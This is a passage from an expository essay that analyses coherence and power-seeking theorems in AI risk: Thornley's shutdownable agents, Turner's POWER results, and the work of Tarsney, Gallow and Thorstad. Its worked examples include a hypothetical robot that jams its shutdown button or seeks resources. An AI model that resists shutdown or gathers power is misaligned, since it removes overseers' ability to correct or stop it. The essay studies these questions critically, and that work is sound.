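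Steve Byrnes, another AI safety researcher in the discussion, observed that in general, if an agent always starts in the same place and no two paths lead to the same state, then any path is the best way to get wherever it ends. Wentworth replied that this was technically correct. Byrnes also noted that physics is reversible in principle, so the state of the world in 2050 contains traces of everything that happened before. A preference never to use one's little finger could then be rewritten as a preference about the exact speeds of air molecules in 2050. He considered this an irrelevant technicality, because many different paths lead to the same state as far as an agent with ordinarily precise measurements can tell. This seems right to me in practice, but the restriction on states then includes a judgment about which differences are too small to count.

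A commenter in the same discussion complained that advocates first say smart systems will be utility maximizers, then answer the triviality objection by restricting the utility functions to the ones that look scary. The commenter asked why we should expect a superintelligence to come from the restricted set. Wentworth said he would once have replied that developers will train systems to use resources efficiently, because people care about resources and can easily measure their use. He now prefers to say that a system which makes and carries out long-term plans must behave as if it maximizes a utility function over distant things. Byrnes would skip the theorems and say that systems with preferences about the distant future are dangerous, so that people can argue about whether anyone will build one. These replies all depend on how people build AI or what it is for, which no improvement to the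 theorem can establish.

### States are too narrow and histories are too wide

A defender of the coherence argument therefore needs a domain that excludes the trivial utility functions but covers the goals an AI might have. Richard Ngo argued in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) that both obvious choices fail.

He begins by noting that the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms apply to an agent's preferences at one moment, among options of which it will get only one. But the claim about advanced AI concerns a series of choices over time, so it needs a definition of coherence for such a series.

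If outcomes are complete world trajectories, no series of choices is incoherent. Ngo's example is a traveler who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. This traveler may value trajectories that contain a round trip. Yudkowsky uses this kind of trip as an example of incoherence, so he can't have meant outcomes to be whole trajectories.

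If outcomes are world states, a coherent agent gives each state a fixed value, adds the expected value of the best course of action from there, and always chooses the action with the highest total. Under this definition, the round trip is incoherent if the traveler could have stayed put. But Ngo knew of no coherence theorem that requires an agent's utility function to be defined over states, and he gave three reasons why the definition causes problems.

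No theorem rules out changes in an agent's utility function over time. Ngo doesn't emphasize this point because he expects a very capable agent to protect its goals from change.

The definition also excludes sensible goals. Suppose you want to write a book so good that at least one person reads it every year for the next thousand years. You couldn't tell from any single state of the world whether you had succeeded, because the records of earlier readers might be lost or forged. Shah gave Ngo the example of someone who wants to play a great song all the way through, and wouldn't be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing that they had played the rest. Nearly everyone sometimes cares about keeping promises or acting honestly, and so cares about more than the state they end in. The same is true of designers who want an AI service to finish within a fixed time and budget.

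Adding a record to express the goal in terms of states, such as a ledger that lists the book's readers for each year, changes the goal. An agent that values the ledger can edit it, just as Omohundro's chess robot could raise its count of games won without playing. Byrnes made the same point in the discussion of the toy theorem, and added that a truly tamper-proof ledger would just be a way of building an agent that cares about trajectories.

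Finally, the traveler never returns to quite the same state, because they are older and remember the trip. Taken literally, the restriction to states therefore rules out nothing, for the same reason that Dreier's fine individuation rules out nothing. In daily life we ignore such differences. If you refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, I would call you inconsistent, even though you've gained the memory of refusing. To rule out the traveler's circle, we have to sort states by the features that people consider important. But the sorting must also allow sensible goals that extend over time, and Ngo thinks the standard arguments no longer apply once it does. He proposed giving up formal coherence as a predictor of behavior and using Shah's notion of goal-directedness, which is openly subjective. He later added a note that he was no longer confident that his two definitions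 were useful, though he stood by the broad argument.

Ngo's conclusion is a little too strong. Many domains lie between final states and complete histories, and for a particular system one of them may be obvious, such as a trading program's profit at the end of each day. A coherence theorem applied to that domain does rule out some behavior by the program. But Ngo's argument undermines the hope that someone could choose a single domain in advance for all advanced AI and justify it without looking at the AI.

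### Are there coherence theorems at all?

Thornley's objection in *There are no coherence theorems* is separate from the problem of domains and applies even if we agree on the outcomes. The first step of the risk argument was that an agent whose choices don't fit expected utility maximization is liable to pursue dominated strategies, and Thornley denies that any theorem establishes this. Neither the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem nor Leonard Savage's later theorem mentions dominated strategies. The "Dutch book" arguments do concern sure losses, but they restrict beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem, a result from statistics, does connect avoiding dominated policies with maximizing expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

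Completeness is the weak point. It forbids *preferential gaps*, where you have no preference between two options because neither is at least as good as the other. Thornley's test for telling a gap from indifference is to improve one option slightly. If you are indifferent between two jars that each hold ten dollars, adding a dollar to one makes you prefer it. But if you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, you may still have no preference after a dollar is added to the egg.

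A money pump against gaps starts with you holding the egg and a dollar. A trader offers the album in exchange, and since you have no preference either way, you may accept. The trader then offers the egg without the dollar for the album, and again you may accept, which leaves you a dollar poorer. But your preferences didn't compel you to accept either offer, and Thornley suggests a rule that avoids the loss: *if you previously turned down some option, don't choose anything that you strictly prefer it to*. Under this rule, once you've given up the egg and the dollar, you keep the album.

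He shows that this rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers. Suppose the agent can take A now, or move on and choose between B and C. The rule could only cause a conflict if it forbade B for being worse than A and left the agent with C, which is worse than B. By transitivity, C would then be worse than A too, so an agent that foresaw this would have taken A at the start and avoided the conflict.

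Losing completeness also affects the arguments for the other axioms. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published the fullest set of money-pump arguments in 2022, and those for transitivity, independence and continuity all require complete preferences. Gustafsson has a stronger pump for completeness, in which the agent's preferences force it into the loss. It relies on the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on what it gave up. Thornley replies that a prediction about AI needs a different principle, that advanced AI systems will in fact ignore what they gave up when they choose. A system that follows Thornley's rule takes what it gave up into account.

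The rule makes behavior depend on the past. If two agents hold the same album, one that used to own the plain egg and a dollar will refuse to trade the album for the egg, while one that never had them may accept. Wentworth's toy theorem can't include such an agent unless its memory is part of the state, and then the paths stop merging. Wentworth holds that coherence concerns *revealed* preferences, the ones we infer from choices, and that a system usually has those even when we describe its preferences in some other way. Thornley thinks that because the agent has to choose something, its choice doesn't show whether it is indifferent or has a gap in its preferences. They disagree partly about the word "preference" and partly about whether capable systems will treat what they gave up as relevant.

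One critic compared Thornley's title to announcing that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem don't always hold. Thornley answered that he had defined "coherence theorem", and that the first step of the risk argument is false however people use the phrase. Shah offered a small theorem of his own, which says that if an agent has a price for moving between any two possible worlds, and no sequence of moves that returns to the start earns a trader a profit, then the agent's preferences don't run in a circle. Thornley accepted the theorem but noted that it falls short of expected utility maximization. Shah agreed, and said he had already made the point about completeness in plainer words when he wrote that no coherence argument requires an agent to have preferences in the first place.

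Two replies are stronger. The same critic found completeness quite reasonable and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful, economically useful system that lacks it without seeming dumb. Another participant pointed to an earlier post by Wentworth, *Why subagents?*, about systems made of several parts that trade only when the change is a strict improvement, such as a committee in which everyone has a veto. The critic liked the example, but argued in a later comment on *There are no coherence theorems* that coherence arguments still apply quite strongly to such systems. There is some support for this, because an agent that accepts only strict improvements never loses the dollar in the pump above but can miss a gain. If a trader offers the album for the plain egg, and would then offer the egg and a dollar for the album, this agent refuses the first swap and misses the dollar. Thornley's rule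 takes later trades into account, which allows the agent to do better.

The critic's other strong point was that an extremely powerful AI might break an axiom in one tiny place that never matters. Strictly speaking, it would have no utility function, but it would be as dangerous as before. Thornley replied that he was disputing a weaker claim, that every agent without a utility function faces at least *some* situation in which it pursues a dominated strategy. That reply is sufficient as a point about the theorems, but not for someone worried about AI risk, because gaps are reassuring only if they occur where they make a difference.

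### Gaps in the right place

Thornley's later work tries to put them there. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The philosopher David Thorstad describes and criticizes this work in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026).

Thornley considers an agent that can leave the button alone, act to make a press less likely, or act to make it more likely. Thorstad lists six assumptions in Thornley's proof. Most are familiar conditions on preference, such as transitivity, and one is that the agent plans by working backward from what it expects to do later. The sixth restricts the domain by assuming that the agent cares only about what results, not about whether it interfered with the button. Thornley proves from these assumptions that if the agent prefers some prospect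 it expects with the button unpressed to some prospect it expects with the button pressed, it will reliably act to prevent the press. If the preference goes the other way, the agent will reliably cause the press.

An agent with no reason to resist or seek shutdown must have no preference between being shut down and carrying on. Completeness makes that impossible for any useful agent. A useful agent prefers a good result, A+, to a mediocre one, A. If it is indifferent between shutdown and A, then by transitivity it prefers A+ to shutdown and has a reason to resist being shut down. If it is indifferent between shutdown and A+, it prefers shutdown to A and sometimes has a reason to press the shutdown button. If its preferences are incomplete, it can prefer A+ to A and still lack a preference between shutdown and either result.

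Thornley's design trains an agent to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Suppose a robot sorts one crate per step. If it leaves its shutdown button alone, someone will press the button after five steps with probability 0.5, and otherwise the robot works for ten steps. It could spend one step jamming the button, which lowers that probability to 0.1.

| | If the run lasts 5 steps | If the run lasts 10 steps | Expected crates |
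|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 5 crates | 10 crates | 7.5 |
| Jams the button | 4 crates | 9 crates | 8.5 |

A robot that maximizes expected crates jams the button, but one that compares only runs of equal length leaves it alone because jamming yields one crate fewer in each column.

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley and several co-authors tested the design on simple agents in gridworlds, small simulated boards that an agent crosses square by square. They measured how well an agent does for each length of run (usefulness) and whether it chooses between lengths at random (neutrality). Such an experiment can show whether training produces the intended pattern of choices in simple agents, but not whether the pattern would survive in a system that understands its own situation and faces pressure to perform.

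Thorstad objects that designs meant to solve the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" in lost performance. The table suggests one source of it. Suppose the robot could spend a step moving out of a forklift's path instead of jamming the button. The numbers in the table could be the same, and a robot that ignores differences in run length would stay where it is. Designers would have to distinguish the interruptions the robot should tolerate from those it should avoid.

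Thorstad also questions whether the assumptions fit. His dog drops something disgusting when asked, although it would rather eat it. He starts his explanation by distinguishing what the dog prefers unconditionally from what it prefers given the request. He adds that some natural responses to Thornley reject the assumption that the agent doesn't care about interfering with its button. An agent that does care has preferences about its own actions, so it falls outside the restricted domain on which Thornley's result depends.

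Others think gaps are essential. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which a machine tries to satisfy human preferences that it has to infer. Every act includes a shutdown instruction, and one requirement is that preferences about the instruction and preferences about the rest of the act don't depend on each other.

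### Would an advanced AI avoid exploitation?

The second step of the risk argument was that capable AI systems don't pursue dominated strategies. The philosopher Adam Bales has examined whether this is likely. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) summarizes his argument that behaving as an expected utility maximizer can have large drawbacks for an agent and only limited benefits. A system that would lose money in some series of trades loses nothing if nobody ever offers it those trades. Grace and others argue that there is still a pressure toward coherence, but that pressure can be weak, and the drawbacks work against it.

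Maximizing utility exactly can also take too much computation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Camara that an agent can work out consistent choices in a reasonable time for some simple classes of utility function, but not for a large class of others. For those, it has to either settle for approximately maximizing its utility, or obey the axioms and fail to maximize its original utility function even approximately.

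Wentworth answers the objection that real agents only approximate the ideal. In his theorem, if a policy comes within ε of the best achievable result, an inconsistent choice between two states implies that their values differ by at most ε, where exact optimality would make them equal. The result therefore weakens gradually as the allowed error grows, and more behavior counts as approximately optimal. For example, the robot that never swaps its fruit comes within 1 of optimal for any set of values that differ by no more than 1.

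Even if neither gaps nor computation prevents advanced AI from maximizing expected utility, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree with Shah that we could infer little about its goals from this alone, since even an "agent" that does nothing fits the description. That is true when utility can range over histories, but if it ranges only over final states, doing nothing, as the motionless robot does, is optimal only if every final state is equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that stronger results are possible, but say that these typically need further assumptions, such as limits on which utility functions an agent can have.

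They also point out that coherence can be local. A program that plans delivery routes may have consistent preferences about routes and none about anything else, including whether anyone runs it again tomorrow. A trader can't build a money pump from its routes and, say, the price of fruit, because the program has no preferences about fruit to exploit. In 2024 they thought most existing AI systems were tools of this sort, with goals limited in time and resources, and they considered general-purpose assistants that understand the wider world the harder case.

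## Do power-seeking theorems survive when utility ranges over whole histories?

Limiting what a utility function may depend on lets a coherence theorem rule out some behavior, but it doesn't show which behavior is best under a typical utility function. The argument for AI risk depends on this, because its fourth step is that an agent with nearly any goal does better if it survives and gathers resources. Several researchers have tried to prove versions of that claim while assuming very little about what the agent wants. Most take all the utility functions in some domain and ask how many favor staying in operation or keeping options open. The answer depends on the domain, and for one domain the tendency to favor these disappears.

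### A robot that can switch itself off

A warehouse robot first chooses between Off and On. If it chooses On, it then puts each of two crates on the left or the right shelf, so the day can end with four arrangements. If it chooses Off, the crates stay on the floor, which brings the number of possible final states to five.

Suppose we know nothing about the robot's goal, so we draw a utility for each final state independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state is equally likely to get the highest utility, and four of the five require On. So On is the better first action with probability 4/5.

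Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019, published 2021) proved general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a *Markov decision process*, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It has a finite list of states and actions, and the current state and action determine the probability of each next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. The agent collects the number for each state it visits, discounted by a factor of γ per step, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total.

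Shutdown in this model is a state that the agent can never leave. The main result about shutdown concerns agents that maximize average reward over an endless run. Rewards along the way make no difference to that average, so what matters is where the agent settles, as in the warehouse. (For agents that discount the future, the theorems need stricter conditions.)

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state s, they average over reward functions the best total the agent could get from s:

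POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can achieve from state s under reward function R. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in, and the factor in front keeps the measure finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A robot that is off receives the same reward forever, so its POWER is the average reward, 1/2. A very patient robot that has just chosen On can settle in the best of four states, so its POWER is close to 4/5, the average of the highest of four uniform numbers. This matches the earlier probability because a fifth uniform number falls below any value m with probability m, so its chance of falling below the highest of the four equals that highest number's average.

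The route to a state with higher POWER is not always more likely to be optimal, though. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment where one route leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3. Under uniformly distributed rewards, the first route is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3.

### What "most" means

The 4/5 came from a random draw, but the theorem doesn't assume any particular distribution. Shuffling a reward function's values among the states in every possible way produces a set of functions that Turner and colleagues call its *orbit*. "Most reward functions favor On" means that in every orbit, at least as many functions strictly favor On as strictly favor Off.

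In the warehouse, if a reward function makes Off strictly best, swapping the rewards for Off and, say, "both crates left" gives a function that makes On strictly best. The swap turns different functions into different functions, so the functions that favor Off can't outnumber those that favor On. The same proof works in larger environments if the futures available after one action include a relabeled copy of those available after the other.

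The count applies even to a robot whose only goal is to be off. If Off has reward 10 and everything else has reward 0, the orbit contains five functions, one for each place the 10 could go, and four of them favor On.

Turner and colleagues could guarantee their result for only half of each orbit, and asked whether more possible swaps would strengthen it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, showed that they would. In the original paper's toy environment, at least three quarters of every orbit favor avoiding shutdown. In the warehouse, at least four fifths do, because Off strictly wins only if it gets a unique highest number, which happens in at most one shuffle in five. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that in *Pac-Man*, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal to die immediately.

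These counts give every member of an orbit the same weight. Turner and colleagues say this in a footnote, and add that an agent may be more likely to end up with some members than others.

### When the record includes every action

Now suppose the robot's utility depends on its whole sequence of actions. It chooses Off or On, then chooses left or right twice. If the log keeps recording commands after shutdown, "Off, left, right" and "Off, right, right" are different histories, even though the robot doesn't move after Off. Four histories begin with Off and four with On. If all eight utilities are drawn independently from the same distribution, each history is equally likely to be best, so the probability that the best one begins with On falls to 1/2.

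If the log stops at shutdown, only one history begins with Off, and the probability returns to 4/5. The differences are larger with ten crates.

| What utility can depend on | Chance that On is best, two crates | Chance that On is best, ten crates |
|---|---|---|
| Number of crates on the left shelf at the end | 3/4 | 11/12 |
| Final position of every crate | 4/5 | 1024/1025 |
| All actions, with a log that stops at shutdown | 4/5 | 1024/1025 |
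| All actions, with a log that continues after shutdown | 1/2 | 1/2 |

(In the first row, "still on the floor" counts as a separate outcome.)

Turner worked this out for a more general agent in 2021. His example agent watches a black-and-white webcam image for 50 steps and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", and nothing it does afterward affects what it sees. Only one observation history follows death, while a vast number follow survival. So when utility depends only on observation histories, nearly every member of every orbit favors survival, by a wider margin than when rewards attach to single states. When utility also depends on actions, the same number of histories follows every first move. We can then swap the histories after any move with those after any other, so no first move is favored. Turner concluded that optimal policies for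 such functions tend to look like random twitching, much like Shah's robot.

Moving from states to histories can strengthen the tendency to seek power or remove it, depending on whether histories count as different when they differ only in actions that don't affect the world. This distinction isn't firm because, as Turner noted, an agent that observes its own last action has observation histories that contain its actions. Observation histories also reveal the agent's actions when the world is fully visible and its processes are reversible, in line with Byrnes's point about physics. One critic proposed attaching a log of actions to every state of a Markov decision process, which leaves the agent's situation the same in practice but gives every state equal POWER.

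The argument for the 4/5 figure is that a robot that is off issues no commands, and a goal that cared which commands it would have issued would be odd. The world still has many possible futures after shutdown, but the robot can't choose among them, so Off gives it one lottery over futures and On gives it several. The log that stops at shutdown therefore seems the more reasonable record for a robot that is really off. Utility still ranges over whole histories, so Shah's construction still supplies a function that favors Off, but more functions favor On.

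But the robot that the 4/5 describes is ambitious only in a very weak sense. Given that On is best, each of the four ways of placing the crates is equally likely to be its favorite. Its placements look random, and the only pattern in its behavior is that it avoids choices that leave few possible histories.

Turner replied to the proposal about action logs that the goals people might give an AI are structured, not random preferences over sequences of actions. He expected the tendency to seek power to persist in practice, for instance if simpler reward functions are more likely. He may be right, but then the conclusion depends on which goals are likely and no longer follows from counting over all functions in the domain.

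### Agents that don't find the best action

Real systems rarely act optimally, and Turner's later work drops the assumption that they do. Turner's doctoral thesis (2022) extends the results to a wide range of decision-making procedures. Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with *retargetability*. A procedure is retargetable if changing its settings, such as its utility function, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. If each setting that leads to Off has several counterparts that lead to On, then most settings lead to On.

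Suppose the warehouse robot pursues its best final state 70% of the time and otherwise picks its first action by tossing a coin. It then chooses On with probability 0.15 when Off is best and 0.85 when an arrangement of crates is best. Four shuffles in five still make On more likely than Off, and with a random goal the overall chance of On is 0.71. By contrast, a machine whose settings never affect whether it presses Off isn't retargetable in this respect, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

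A chess program looks several moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches. A commenter on Turner's work described an experiment in which someone replaced those scores with random numbers, and programs that looked further ahead still consistently beat those that didn't look as far. Positions with more legal moves lead to more scored positions, and so are more likely to lead to an extreme score. A deeper search therefore tends to favor mobility, which happens to be valuable in ordinary chess.

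Turner and Tadepalli speculate that learning algorithms will become more retargetable as they become more useful. This is plausible, because developers want methods they can point at many different tasks. Retargetability supports the claim that the same procedure could produce a power-seeking system, but how often it would do so depends on which settings developers choose and what training produces from them.

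### Resources that never hurt

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe divided into regions, rather than counting utility functions. At each step the agent allocates resources such as energy, matter or technology, and the allocation determines which actions it can take in each region. Its utility is the sum of separate utilities for the final state of each region. Resources only add to the available actions, so by assumption they are never a disadvantage.

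"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" considers a region whose state the agent doesn't care about. A *cheap lunch* there is a plan that needs some resources but eventually returns at least as many, like a solar panel that generates as much energy as it took to make. The paper proves that if the plan uses only resources the agent wasn't using elsewhere, adding it never lowers the agent's utility.

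Suppose our robot has three units of charge, and shelving a crate takes two. It can shelve one crate with a unit left over. If it spends that unit on a solar panel in the neighbor's yard and gets three units back, it can shelve a second crate. A robot that wants both crates shelved strictly prefers to build the panel, but one that wants only one crate shelved is indifferent. For the second robot, the result doesn't show that it will take over the yard, only that its goal gives it no reason not to.

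Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that such an agent leaves humans alone only if its utility function assigns value to the state of the regions humans occupy, and even then it may not. For example, if the robot values an undisturbed yard at 1 and a second shelved crate at 5, it builds the panel. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also predict that the agent will trade and cooperate, but only while this brings it more than taking resources by force.

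The theorem covers every utility function of this form, so it doesn't require drawing one at random. It relies on the value of a history in the model being the value of its final state, which means that utility can't depend on whether the robot entered someone else's yard to get its charge. If utility can depend on the whole history, "shelved two crates without trespassing" can rank above "shelved two crates after trespassing", so getting extra charge by trespassing can lower the robot's utility. To apply the theorem to a trained system, someone has to argue that training produces goals about final states and that those goals don't depend on how the system obtained its resources.

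### Decision trees and near-absolute power

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses a more general setting, finite decision trees in which an agent moves through choices and chance events to a final outcome. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, although he doubts that money-pump arguments justify this. His "random agent" draws its utility function from any distribution that meets three conditions: shuffling a function's utilities among outcomes doesn't change its probability, no region of possible utility functions has probability zero, and the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent among all outcomes.

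At any point in a decision tree, the agent can bring about some set of lotteries over outcomes. Tarsney's simplest notion of power compares these sets. If one branch offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the bigger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1, and will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. Tarsney argues that survival roughly fits this pattern, because a dead agent has only one lottery and a living agent could get about the same one by doing nothing.

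Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so he also compares sets after relabeling outcomes, much as Turner does. The results here are weaker. If the smaller set fits inside the larger one after relabeling, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set, and strictly more likely if the relabeled set lies in the larger one's interior.

He then proves that no ranking by power can cover every pair of options and still predict what a random agent does. His example has four outcomes and two branches. In the first branch, the agent can choose one outcome to rule out, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can choose one outcome to have probability 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

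| Agent | Expected utility, strike one out | Expected utility, raise one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance at the one good outcome. Which branch gives more useful power depends on which type of agent is more common, and we can't infer that from our ignorance about goals.

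The prediction that agents will seek power is stronger when they have opportunities for near-absolute power. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, so no other position has higher expected utility under any utility function. Tarsney therefore thinks the results are more informative about an AI with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. They are much less informative if future AIs live among many rivals, where seeking power is risky and closes off other attractive options, as it does for people today.

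Tarsney's framework puts outcomes at the ends of the tree but doesn't specify how finely to describe them. If each outcome is a whole history that includes the agent's actions, two different first moves never lead to the same outcome. A robot that stands idle and a robot that switches itself off then bring about different outcomes, so it is no longer true that survival offers everything death does. Absolute power is also impossible, because any action the agent takes to get it rules out every history in which it acted otherwise. Only the comparison after relabeling is left, and it gives 4/5 or 1/2 in the warehouse, depending on the log.

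Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about agents' preferences over their own actions, they are no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it, so they may still tend to seek power on balance. The warehouse example supports this if such preferences are added to preferences about final states. Suppose the robot has uniform utilities between 0 and 1 for the five final states, plus a preference for On over Off drawn uniformly between −D and D. For D of 1 or more, the chance that it chooses On is 1/2 + 0.15/D, which is 65% when D is 1 and 51.5% when D is 10. The chance always stays above 50%, but only slightly when the robot cares much more about its actions than about the crates.

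### Random desires about whole worlds

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign a number to each complete way the world could be. He supposes that we know nothing about these desires and treat them as a random sample, then asks whether Sia has a better than 1/n chance of choosing some particular option from a menu of n. This is a low bar, since with a hundred options, a 2% chance of choosing one of them counts as a bias toward it.

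He finds three biases. Sia leans toward choices that leave less to chance, toward preserving her current desires, and toward choices that give her more options later. He finds no general bias toward survival, self-improvement, technology or resources, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had listed as means that agents with many different goals would pursue.

The first bias comes from averaging, and it can be weak. Suppose Sia can have outcome A, outcome B, or a coin flip between C and D, and the four utilities are drawn independently from the same uniform distribution. The coin flip's expected utility is the average of two utilities, so it is less often extreme. The coin flip is best with probability 7/24, about 29%, while A and B are each best about 35% of the time.

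Two of the biases can conflict. Answering a question about his paper, Gallow explained that an early action that gives Sia more later choices is favored because more plans include it, but disfavored because it makes the future less predictable. He said he didn't know which effect would be stronger in the questioner's example. In the warehouse nothing is left to chance, so only the first effect applies, and Sia would choose On with probability 4/5. This holds even though her desires concern whole worlds, because a world in which the robot is off contains no further choices by the robot.

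Gallow also separates the value of having something from the reasons to pursue it. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. Gallow argues that calling such drawbacks small for a superintelligence already assumes something about its desires, since a drawback is something the agent doesn't want. His example is an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to seek a bigger brain or a stock of raw materials, because getting them would delay the milk.

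Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, three philosophers who write on AI risk, cite Gallow's results and say that the exact strength of such arguments is still under investigation.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises three objections to the model of Turner and colleagues. One is that the theorem concerns the wrong premise. The argument for catastrophe needs AI systems that seek enough power over humanity to disempower it. A tendency to avoid shutdown explains why such systems would be hard to stop once they existed, but not why they would exist. Turner and colleagues call their claim that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense a conjecture that extrapolates from their results. Their definition of power doesn't show that agents would seek power over humanity either, because an agent gains POWER whenever it becomes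 better able to achieve a range of goals, which could include drinking green tea or saving whales. Turner and colleagues also say they don't yet understand formally when their agents would disempower others. Tarsney makes a related point with the example of friends ordering a pizza. If everyone would defer to anyone's suggestion, each friend has absolute power over the toppings without reducing anyone else's.

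Another objection is that designers could easily remove the threat. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it. In the warehouse, let Off lead to a dream in which the robot counts sheep and can settle on any number from 1 to 16. There are now 16 final states after Off and 4 after On, so a random robot chooses Off with probability 16/20, by the same calculation that earlier favored avoiding the off switch.

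A defender can accept that a theorem about shutdown has such an easy fix, or say that a sophisticated robot would see that all sixteen dreams are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has sympathy for the second answer but points out that it gives up counting states. That seems correct, because if sixteen sheep counts should get one utility, someone could equally ask whether four arrangements of crates should. A defender can reply that an AI's goals will probably distinguish more between states of the outside world than between private dreams. This is a reasonable guess, but the theorem was supposed to hold without assumptions about the content of the goals.

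Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent maximizes its own values, not permuted versions of them. If it values shutdown most, it has no reason to stay on just because most permutations of its utility function would favor staying on. The number of such permutations matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them, and Thorstad doubts this. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he doesn't think he could easily have had those numbers reversed. Adding blackmail and murder to the options quickly increases the number of permutations that favor crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime.

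His analogy favors the optimist too much, because he had a human upbringing and people dispute whether training gives an AI comparable values. He concedes that the question is hard to assess with Turner and colleagues' model, which doesn't include value learning or training. But the objection only requires that training favor some functions in an orbit over others, as any training that works at all does, so it can hold even if AI values aren't good.

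Thorstad's earlier working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, examined a range of these theorems, and Tarsney's paper partly answers it. Tarsney agrees that the existing theorems depend on substantial assumptions about goals and environments, and offers his decision trees as a more general version. He doesn't try to answer the objection about permutations. He says he hasn't argued that the goals of actual AI agents will be random or close to it, and that for all he has shown, they could have predictable values that make them reluctant to seek power.

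### Why would training resemble a random draw?

None of the theorems gives a reason to think that training would pick a system's utility function at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but answer that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Gallow grants the random draw for the sake of argument, but calls it a fair concern that a system trained for some task is more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless alternatives.

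In the warehouse example, the random part may contribute very little. Suppose training gives the robot its intended goal 95% of the time and a random one otherwise. If the intended goal is to be off at closing time, the robot chooses On at closing time with probability 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%. If the intended goal is to have both crates on the left shelf, it chooses On with probability 0.95 + 0.04, or 99%. The designers' choice of task accounts for nearly all of the difference. In the second case, the robot's reason to stay on comes from the task, and we knew it before counting any permutations.

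Turner has become one of the stronger critics of applying the early results to real systems. In 2023 he added a note to his work on histories that called its narrow technical claims correct but the work "practically irrelevant to alignment." He argued that real policies aren't optimal, and that rewards change a network's parameters during training rather than giving it a goal to maximize. Whatever goals the system ends up with are a product of those changes, so on this view even a complete count of reward functions wouldn't show which goals trained systems tend to have.

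People who still find the theorems suggestive could replace the random draw with a better estimate of which goals training produces. Gallow thinks the part of his setup that critics can reasonably reject is his probability distribution over Sia's desires, and he asks anyone who rejects it to say which distribution to use instead.

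## Can simplicity tell real goals from trivial utility functions?

Gallow asked critics of the random draw to name a better distribution over goals. One answer is to give short utility functions more weight than long ones, which also suggests a way to tell real goals from trivial utility functions. A trivial utility function restates the behavior it explains, so it should be at least as long as a description of that behavior. A real goal such as "win at chess" takes three words and predicts many moves.

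Ronny Fernandez, who thought Shah's argument misses a connection between coherence and goals, proposed a simplicity test in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. On his account, a system has a goal if the shortest program that predicts its behavior does so by treating it as an expected utility maximizer. He imagines sending someone a program that predicts the behavior of Shah's twitching robot. One such program prints "twitch" repeatedly. Another models the whole world and picks the actions that best serve a utility function that rewards whatever the twitches in fact cause. The second program is longer and predicts no better, so by this test the robot has no goal. A chess program is more usefully described by its goal. Someone could work out its next move by hand from the source code, but would usually do better to ask how they would try to win from that position.

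### A table with 2,046 entries

Suppose that at each of ten steps, a robot sees a light on its left or right and then moves left or right. Its policy has to specify a move after every possible sequence of observations, from length 1 to length 10. There are 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 such sequences. Each move takes one bit to record, so a full table of the policy takes 2,046 bits.

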